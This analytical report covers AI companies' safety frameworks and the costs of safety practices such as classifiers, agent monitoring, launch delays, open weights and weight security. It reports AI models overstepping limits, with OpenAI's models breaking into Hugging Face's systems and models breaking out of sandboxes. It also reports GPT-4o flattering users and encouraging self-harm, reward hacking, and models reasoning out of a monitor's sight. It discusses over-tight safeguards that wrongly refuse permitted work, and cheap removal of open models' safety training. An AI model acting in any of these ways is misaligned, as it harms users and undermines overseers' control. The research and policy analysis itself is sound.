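The frameworks have become similar, according to METR's review of their common elements. All twelve cover safeguards for released models, accountability and future updates, and eleven cover security for model weights. Nine give conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. But frameworks with the same headings can cover different risks. Cohere's, for example, focuses on its business customers and deals with malware and illegal discrimination.

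METR recorded whether a framework contained each element. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI instead graded how well the twelve frameworks met 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on any criterion it never mentioned, and a vague promise ("we may consider") scored less than a firm one. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

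The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a framework would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. That is three times the median score. If companies had fully copied one another's best ideas, the median would equal the ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
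| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The real gap is probably somewhat smaller. Grading involved judgment, and taking the highest of twelve grades on each criterion tends to select generous ones. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall and received the highest grade on several criteria. Companies outside the frontier received the highest grade on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because bold promises are easier to make when a company's models are too weak to trigger them. But even a much smaller gap would show that companies can adopt a framework without adopting the best parts of other companies' frameworks.

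The grades also cover only written commitments. A company may do more than it promised, or less, as xAI did with Grok 4.

### Why the content stays thin

Outsiders can see at once whether a framework exists, but grading twelve of them took four researchers and more than 100,000 words of notes. A company therefore gets much of the credit just for publishing. METR's sample wording, and later the Seoul pledge and the laws, set out which headings to include, so companies produced similar documents.

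Specific promises are also riskier than vague ones. Under S.B. 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a statement about what the company "may" do is hard to violate. The law could therefore make frameworks both more common and less specific. But the law isn't the only cause of vaguer wording. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" of certain threats, but by August, a month before California enacted the law, the wording had become "may notify".

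Specific thresholds can also distort a company's judgment of its own models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

A more sympathetic explanation is that nobody yet knows what to promise. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at models that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, but later replaced the figure with "substantially accelerating". This made the threshold harder to check, though the original figure may have been little more than a guess. Karnofsky argues that rigid promises about an uncertain future can commit a company to the wrong precautions and lead staff to satisfy the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose.

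Uncertainty can't explain why the governance sections are weak, though, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Appointing a risk officer is inexpensive for a company of this size and the appointment is public, so the practice should have spread if only cost and visibility mattered.

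The more likely obstacle is that an officer or auditor with authority could stop a launch that the chief executive wants. In the adoption rule, c would have to include this loss of control as well as the salary. Some companies may have such officers without mentioning them in their frameworks, but that would be odd, because disclosing them would probably earn praise.

### What others can do with a thin document

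Defenders of frameworks can reply that a weak published framework is still more useful than none. METR hoped in 2023 that outsiders would compare and criticize the frameworks, and that regulators would later borrow from what worked. Outsiders have since compared them, but it is harder to show that the comparisons made companies improve. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index after publishing a more detailed framework, but it was also preparing for new legal deadlines.

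Published promises do give critics something definite to ask about. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". When reporters asked whether the company had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The framework obliged Google to explain itself, but no independent body could decide whether the explanation was good enough.

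Lawmakers have more power and have made good use of the template. S.B. 53 requires frameworks to cover many of the subjects that companies had already chosen, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and regular updates. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

S.B. 53 also improves on most of the documents it drew from by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic already kept a log of its changes voluntarily, and the law makes this practice mandatory for its rivals. Stelling and colleagues had criticized two of them, Google DeepMind and xAI, for weakening their frameworks without explanation.

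The template can also limit what lawmakers require. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation if politicians cared enough about the risks. So far they seem to have limited regulation instead, since CSIS found that only the modest state bills passed. A law that makes developers keep their own promises is only as strict as those promises. The next set of standards may come from the companies too. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three developers plan to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

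## What safety practices cost the company that adopts them

The adoption rule used invented numbers for cost. A real safety practice burdens a developer in up to five ways: it can use computing power, require staff and engineering work, cause the developer to refuse customers by mistake, create delays, and make the developer give up business. Developers have published useful figures for computing power and refusals, but very little on the other three.

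| Cost | How to measure it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Extra computing as a share of the computing it protects | The developer |
| Staff and engineering | Hours worked, plus the projects those people would otherwise have done | The developer; outside evaluators know their own hours |
| Mistaken refusals | Share of harmless requests blocked, and how many of those customers leave | The developer; customers and testers can count blocks on their own requests |
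| Delay | Sales after a late launch compared with the forecast for an earlier one | The developer; rivals see which customers switch to them |
| Business given up | Value of the contracts and products turned down | The developer and the customers it turned away |

### Computing power

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's new monitoring system requires additional compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, which also happens during training when a model learns by trial and error. The system covers training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by the more capable Astra.

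OpenAI's monitoring adds 20 units of computing to every 100 units of work it monitors, so even in a cluster that ran only monitored work, it would use 20 units out of 120, or a sixth. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates this share when it describes OpenAI as "Dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to monitoring. Outsiders can't calculate the share for the whole company because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes, OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors.

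Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its misuse classifiers, from early 2025, added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude. The version Anthropic described in January 2026 adds about 1%. If a developer spent $15 billion a year running models for customers, the first version would add $3.6 billion to that and the second $150 million.

Anthropic's engineers first replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that examines both together. This more than halved successful jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) but needed 50% more computing. They then added a *probe*, a small calculation that detects signs of harmful content in numbers Claude already produces while writing an answer. The classifier now examines only the conversations the probe flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper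 on the new system, reports that this takes a fortieth of the computing the classifier would need alone. The published figures are consistent, since increasing the original 23.7% overhead by half gives about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives formulas that show why probes need so little compute. Suppose a model represents each token (a word or part of one) with H numbers, and a text has L tokens. A simple probe that averages over the text needs LH + 2H operations. A separate monitoring model with P parameters has to process the whole text, which takes about 2PL operations. If H is 5,000, L is 1,000 and P is 8 billion, the probe needs about 5 million operations and the separate model 16 trillion. But the probe loses this advantage if it can't use the original model's calculations, because someone then has to run the text through another model.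 Developers have access to their own models' calculations, but customers who rent a model usually don't.

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 1% are for different tasks. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for dangerous chemistry and biology, while OpenAI's monitors check long runs by AI agents for break-ins, data theft and sabotage. Both systems start with inexpensive detectors and pass suspicious cases to a more expensive second stage, so the cost depends heavily on how much gets passed on. If the second stage adds 36% to the cost of the traffic it examines, the average overhead is about 1% when the first stage flags 3% of traffic and 18% when it flags half.

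The design could have spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, since Anthropic published it seven months before OpenAI announced its system. But OpenAI built its system after its own accident and did not credit Anthropic, and engineers have long used inexpensive checks to decide where to use expensive ones.

The real cost of computing also depends on whether the developer has spare capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because Astra was using so much capacity. A company this short of chips may have to give up sales to run monitoring, and those sales may be worth more than the chips and electricity the monitoring uses.

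### Staff and evaluation time

Wages are probably a small part of the cost. Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break its new classifiers, which is about one person's working year. Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI took six people four months, or two working years in total. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of how easily people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, lists 15 contributors. If each safety employee cost $1 million a year, a team of 500 would cost $500 million, or 1% of a company's $50 billion annual revenue.

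Safety engineering can cost a company much more than the engineers' wages because it interrupts other work. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI isolated code it didn't trust, cut riskier work off from the internet and decided case by case which paused projects could resume. OpenAI wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure or headcount. Its monitoring system can also interrupt research. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A false alarm late at night could therefore hold up an expensive training run.

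### Customers refused by mistake

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that Anthropic said in 2025 was not statistically significant. The 2026 version refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests a fall in refusals, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different traffic.

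Mistaken refusals became a bigger issue in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards covering cybersecurity as well as biology. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned them conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". That meant accepting more mistaken refusals to avoid delay. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a higher figure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found that Fable handed about 8% of its tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

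These figures include requests that Anthropic meant to block, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.05%. The harm to customers also depends on what happens after a request is blocked. An answer from Opus 4.8 may be good enough, but software developers who connected to Fable directly got no answer unless they had set up a fallback. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

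Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. In August, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The most recent figures are for Fable 5.2, released in November, which blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by 60% and biology blocks by 40% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, according to Anthropic. Fewer blocks could result from better accuracy or a more lenient filter, and outsiders would need to test both harmless and dangerous requests to tell which.

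None of these figures measure how much money the refusals cost. To estimate that, Anthropic would have to compare how often customers cancel after a mistaken block with how often similar customers cancel without one.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month, finishes a model and then holds it back for one month. It keeps selling its existing models, so it doesn't lose the whole $4.2 billion. The estimate below rests on three assumptions:

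- The new model would raise the company's revenue by 10%, or $417 million a month.
- Postponing a sale costs the company interest at 10% a year.
- If a rival has a comparable model on sale first, customers worth 5% of revenue leave for each month the rival is ahead, and they stay away for a year.

Some of the extra sales would only be postponed. A bank that wants AI to rewrite its old software may wait a month and then pay for the same job. But a subscriber who would have joined in October won't pay twice in November, so that month's fee is lost. If all the extra sales are postponed, the company loses only a month's interest on $417 million, or about $3.5 million.

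The cost of losing existing customers during a one-month delay depends on how far behind the nearest rival is. If the rival is at least a month behind, no customers switch. If the rival is level with the company, it leads for the whole month, and the company loses 5% of a year's revenue, or $2.5 billion.

| Nearest rival's position | Cost if the extra sales are postponed | Cost if they are lost |
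|---|---|---|
| A month or more behind | $3.5 million | $417 million |
| Half a month behind | $1.25 billion | $1.67 billion |
| Level | $2.50 billion | $2.92 billion |

The same one-month delay can therefore cost less than 0.01% of annual revenue or nearly 6%. A company with a clear lead can afford to wait, but the delay may be very expensive for one in a close race. These figures are for lost revenue. Lost profit would be smaller, because the company saves the cost of serving the missing customers. If the company was already short of computing power, it also couldn't have made all the extra sales.

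There is little evidence about how customers behave. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that when US restrictions took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, about 100 cybersecurity leaders argued that a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was filling the gap. They wanted the government to lift the ban, so they had a reason to stress how quickly rivals could benefit. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition for an international system that could slow AI development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes signatories' view that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any developer from slowing down alone. Based on the figures above, this view describes a close race well but is too pessimistic for a company several months ahead.

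The estimate for holding back a finished model assumes that work on the next model continues. Stopping training, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer of 2026, can delay later models too. If every later model also arrived a month late, and the company had expected its revenue to double each year, it would earn about 5.6% less than planned at any given time. On planned revenue of $50 billion, that is $2.8 billion a year, even if no customer switched to a rival.

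### Business given up

A developer can also lose business when its safeguards work as intended. Fable blocks penetration testing (in which security specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses) and most biology research, both legitimate work that customers would pay for. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic also deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of another model, Claude Opus 5. This presumably made the model less useful to security firms.

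Anthropic recovers some of this lost business by checking who its customers are. Organizations can apply to its verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and those it approves can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable. Vetting applicants costs Anthropic less than the revenue it recovers. Verification doesn't help when the developer objects to the use itself, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The value of these lost contracts is hard to estimate because the company never learns what later orders they would have brought.

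### Which costs engineering can reduce

A fall in cost can change whether a practice spreads. In the adoption rule, suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of telling whether a developer has an effective filter (v = 0.5), and the filter prevents 3 points of harm to the developer. With R and p(n) as before, the first developer to adopt the filter gains 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8 points. Assume that engineering costs 3 points, each 1% of extra computing costs 0.5 points, and mistaken refusals cost 2 points at the original rate of 0.38%.

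The 2025 filter then costs 3 + 11.9 + 2 = 16.9 points, so no developer adopts it first. Even if a developer's four rivals all had the filter, and we assume it lost no customers because they had nowhere less strict to go, adopting it would cost 14.9 points and bring a gain of only 12. With the 2026 figures for computing and refusals, the cost falls to 3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 3.8 points, so every developer would adopt the filter without waiting for a rival. The point values are invented, but Anthropic measured the falls in computing and refusals.

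*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers some evidence that drawbacks like computing cost and refusals discourage adoption, since it reports that they "limited the deployment viability" of the first version. But Anthropic and OpenAI both switched on filters in 2025, before the cheaper design came out, to meet promises in their frameworks. Lower costs probably matter more to developers that made no such promise. Those developers can also save on research because Anthropic published its method.

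General improvements in efficiency also reduce the cost of monitoring. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*, reports that OpenAI's engineers said they had found a way to halve the cost of inference. If the same method works on the monitors, a job that cost $100 to run and $20 to monitor would cost $50 to run and $10 to monitor. The overhead would still be 20%, but the developer would pay half as much for it.

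However, monitoring may not keep getting cheaper. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In a November study, OpenAI found that better-trained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable. Developers may then need more expensive methods to get the same protection.

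The cost of delay doesn't fall in the same way. Engineers can automate some tests, but they can't do much to speed up slow laboratory trials like the one Anthropic supported on biological risk. A month's delay also costs more as a company grows. At $100 billion in revenue, every figure in the delay table would double. The revenue a developer gives up by refusing certain work also tends to grow, because a more capable model could do more of that work.

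Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had put safeguards for its model weights in place against less sophisticated attackers at "reasonable costs", but that higher levels of security might be impossible without collective action. Even with better software, companies would still need government help against the most capable states. So engineering is most likely to help filters and monitoring spread, and least likely to help pauses, refusals of profitable work and the strictest security.

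### Savings, sales and reasons to shade the figures

Some of this spending also improves the product, so its net cost is lower than the computing bill. OpenAI's extra safety training is meant to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. A business that uses an AI agent to repair its software doesn't want one that has learned to make the tests pass without fixing the bug. Monitoring for data theft and destructive actions should also appeal to companies that give agents access to their systems.

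It is harder to show that business buyers pay more for safety. Anthropic had the largest share of business spending in Menlo Ventures' figures despite its filters, so the filters evidently didn't drive most customers away. But Claude's skill at programming may explain its popularity better. Customers who want reliability also have reason to pay only for the safeguards that benefit them. A bank's work doesn't improve when a filter stops someone else from making a biological weapon, though the public is safer.

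Developers have reasons to overstate or understate these costs. A large cost makes a precaution look like a sacrifice and supports the case for imposing it on rivals too. In November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in the proposal that pausing its most capable models had carried a competitive cost. That is plausible, but OpenAI was asking for rules that would impose similar costs on its rivals.

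Investors and customers give companies the opposite incentive. Fortune (2026) noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and an OpenAI spokesperson had already promised not to pass the cost of monitoring on to customers. Anthropic also had a new method to promote when it published its 1% figure, though it gave enough detail for rivals to try the method on their own models. OpenAI's 20% figure is harder to check, because only OpenAI knows which work it monitors and how many alerts its detectors pass on.

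## How business models limit which practices a developer can adopt

How a developer earns money or distributes its models can rule out some safety practices. A company that lets anyone download a model can't switch that model off later, even if all its rivals can switch off theirs. The table compares four business models, which companies often combine. OpenAI, for example, sells access to businesses, runs ChatGPT for the public and has released open-weight models. In the last column, "backer" means the government or parent company that a developer depends on.

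| Practice | Paid access through own servers | Open weights | Mass consumer product | Dependence on a backer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening users | Easy for large accounts | Impossible | Expensive, and puts users off | Easy, but the backer may choose the users |
| Classifiers on live traffic | Possible, at a falling cost | Users can remove them | Possible, but mistaken blocks annoy many people | Possible unless the backer objects |
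| Recalling a model | Easy | Impossible | Possible | Possible, and the backer may force it |
| Securing the weights | Expensive, but protects sales | Useful only before release | Expensive, but protects sales | Expensive, but the backer may help |
| Withholding a release | Costs sales | Possible, but gives up the benefits of openness | Costs users | The backer may decide |

### Paid access

A developer that runs its model on its own servers handles every request itself. This lets it check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules, and patch or withdraw a faulty model (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Anthropic's classifiers and verification programs depend on this control. Protecting the weights also makes some commercial sense, because a thief could offer the same model for less.

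A developer can still lose revenue if customers object to these practices. To detect misuse spread over many conversations, a developer has to keep records of them, which a bank or hospital may not accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists "data retention issues" with Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter, alongside some unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI. He doesn't estimate how much each reason mattered.

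Some paid services also weaken the developer's control. Many businesses want to *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used a developer's own fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's protections. The closed model's developer can screen the examples or stop selling the service, but an open-weight developer can do neither.

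### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters that came with it. Refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. *MAIAM* cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

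A developer can recall a flawed model if it hosts the model itself, but not if it has released the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but the existing copies would still have worked.

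A developer that releases its models' weights gains less from copying a rival's safeguards. If Anthropic builds a better misuse classifier, such a developer can copy it for its own website, but people who want to avoid the classifier can run the model elsewhere. Companies that host open models for paying customers could also screen for misuse, but each would have to decide to do so.

### Substitutes before release

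An open-weight developer has to do most of its safety work before publishing the weights. It can, for example, train its own model for misuse and test how dangerous it becomes. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), training versions to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. These versions still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" danger threshold.

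OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold, and OpenAI concluded they couldn't. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

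The second question is a weak safeguard on its own. If ten developers in turn each release a model 5% more capable than the best one available, each can call its own contribution small, but the last model is 63% more capable than the best one available at the start. The first question avoids this problem because the danger threshold doesn't move when a rival releases a model.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. According to Casper and colleagues, defenses added after the main training had survived only a few hundred steps of other researchers' attacks. One filtering method used less than 1% of the model's training compute but also removed many harmless documents.

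But even 10,000 steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, not counting the work of finding suitable examples. A filtered model can also answer dangerous questions if someone gives it the right textbook. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A newer method, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), trains a model with risky knowledge in separate, removable modules. A developer could serve the whole model to vetted biologists and leave out the biology module for everyone else. Supporting five such combinations took a fifth as much compute as training five models on filtered data. The experiments only went up to 5 billion parameters, though, while Meta's latest open model has 816 billion.

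The simplest substitute is for a developer to offer a model through its own servers for some months, see how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare. Once the weights are out, though, the developer has no more control than if it had published them on the first day.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

The strongest argument for open weights is that any researcher can study the model without permission, while evaluators embedded at a closed developer see only what the developer lets them see. Casper and colleagues note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. In the adoption rule, open weights raise v for claims about how a model behaves, though they reveal less about how the developer trained it.

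The argument became a public dispute in July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions". The signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". But they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed providers concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

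Twenty-five companies signed at first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that the number had reached 235 by August 2. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. The adoption rule would predict their change of mind, since signing required little of them and their absence had been conspicuous, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic never signed.

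Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop criminals. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". But he proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and cited the research on removable modules as a promising way to make open ones safer.

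Amodei and the signatories disagreed mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense would take years. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Tests would settle only part of the dispute, because they can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers will respond.

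Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia, which signed, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic competes with free models. A common testing rule would also be harder for open developers to meet, because Anthropic could rely partly on its filters, while an open model would have to be safe enough without them. That difference is justified if the tests measure real danger, since attackers can remove an open model's filters. The US government's telecommunications agency had concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it advised building the capacity to monitor them and act later.

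### Consumer products

A company that serves the public can filter and recall its model as easily as one that serves businesses, but it has more difficulty screening its users. If an identity check costs $1, checking 500 million users costs $500 million, and many people using a free service will leave rather than upload a passport. A developer with 5,000 business accounts could spend $1,000 investigating each one, for a total of $5 million.

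Mass use also affects which harms a company takes seriously. People harmed by a chatbot, or their families, can sue its maker. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. These suits raise h for safeguards that protect users, but they raise it less for a filter against biological weapons, whose likely victims are strangers rather than users.

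Flattery is a more awkward problem for developers that depend on mass use, because it may make people use a chatbot more. OpenAI still reversed a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. But it had an earlier version ready to use and was under public criticism. Withdrawing a popular model with no good replacement would be much harder.

### Governments and parent companies

If a developer can recall its model, a government can force it to do so. The US restrictions of June 2026 took Anthropic's most powerful model off the market, which the government could not have done if the weights had already been on other people's computers. Government customers can also press for fewer limits, as the Pentagon did over military use. But a government can also help a developer with the strictest security for its weights.

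In a subsidiary such as Google DeepMind or xAI, the parent usually makes the final decision on whether to withhold a model. A rich parent can absorb the cost of a delay better than a company that sells only AI models, but it can also overrule a subsidiary that wants to wait.

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a precedent for such a conflict. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to accept independent directors. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream. In a paper that Gioino describes, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School conclude that the directors brought about the outcome they had tried to prevent.

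### What ownership and legal form change

Anthropic tried to protect itself from shareholder pressure before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, whose board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This makes it harder for a shareholder to argue that the board broke its duty by delaying a profitable model, but it doesn't require the board to delay one. OpenAI has had the same legal form since October 2025.

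Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Outside shareholders therefore can't simply vote for faster releases.

It is less clear whether the trust could stop the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Fried told Gioino in June, before Anthropic published the terms of its listing, that a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. He considered this an advantage, because trustees who can lose their positions have a reason not to go too far. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out in October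 that the trust agreement wasn't public.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Fried argues that the episode harmed safety by the directors' own standards, because the board members who cared most about it lost their seats and prominent safety researchers later left. But the case is an imperfect test of a safety veto. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and people still dispute what lay behind the decision. A board that could point to a failed safety test might keep the support of more of its staff.

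Voting control lets founders act on their own beliefs, whatever those are. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, which has made quite different choices from Anthropic about safety and openness. In the adoption rule, supervoting shares let a founder's existing convictions count toward h.

A company with large commitments to buy computing needs sales, whoever owns its shares. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue, though the burden is lighter than that because revenue is growing quickly. The $131 billion the company had on hand before the listing would cover about a sixth of the commitments. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will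 admit embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

Going public also brings new disclosure, but mainly for investors. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else.

### Companies that changed how they release models

If business models limit safety practices, a company's practices should change when it switches between closed and open release. Meta has switched twice. It built its reputation on the open Llama models, then kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in April 2026. When it released a newer version in September, it wouldn't say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On October 15 it published the weights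 of Muse Spark Open.

Meta adapted its safeguards to the method of release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the open version received additional safety training and met the release thresholds in the company's framework. According to the model card, quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), this training was for use "without system guardrails". Lambert thinks the model was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would mean that the training lowered its score on a general index of ability by only one point.

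Meta used a license in place of screening. The license includes an acceptable use policy and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to sign a separate agreement. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Days earlier, Meta had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Meta can therefore still filter and recall its most capable model, though it may have kept Wonder closed only to sell access.

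OpenAI, normally a closed developer, took on the new practice of testing a model through hostile fine-tuning when it released gpt-oss. It published its method in August 2025 and hoped that others would use it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release, and Meta didn't mention one when it announced Muse Spark Open.

This fits poorly with the claim that inexpensive, visible practices spread, because the test costs far less than training a frontier model and its results are easy to publish. A smaller developer may lack OpenAI's skill at fine-tuning, but Meta doesn't. The more likely obstacle is that a bad result may force an open-weight developer to retrain the model or cancel the release, whereas a closed developer can add a filter and still sell the model.

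## Security of model weights and laboratories

Stealing a closed model's weights has much the same effect as releasing them openly. The thief can bypass every filter and customer check, and the developer never prepared the model to be used without them. Even if Anthropic keeps a dangerous model off the market, a foreign agency that copies the weights can use it. Theft also makes a pause in training less effective, because the thief can continue from the last version.

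SecurityWeek points out that a skilled attacker can copy weights without altering the original file, so the developer may not find out about the theft. The harm depends on the thief. An intelligence service would probably keep its copy secret, so a filter against amateur bioterrorists would still be mostly effective. A criminal might sell copies, and an angry employee might post the weights online for anyone to use.

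### RAND's five levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. They defined each level by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized crime groups and insiders |
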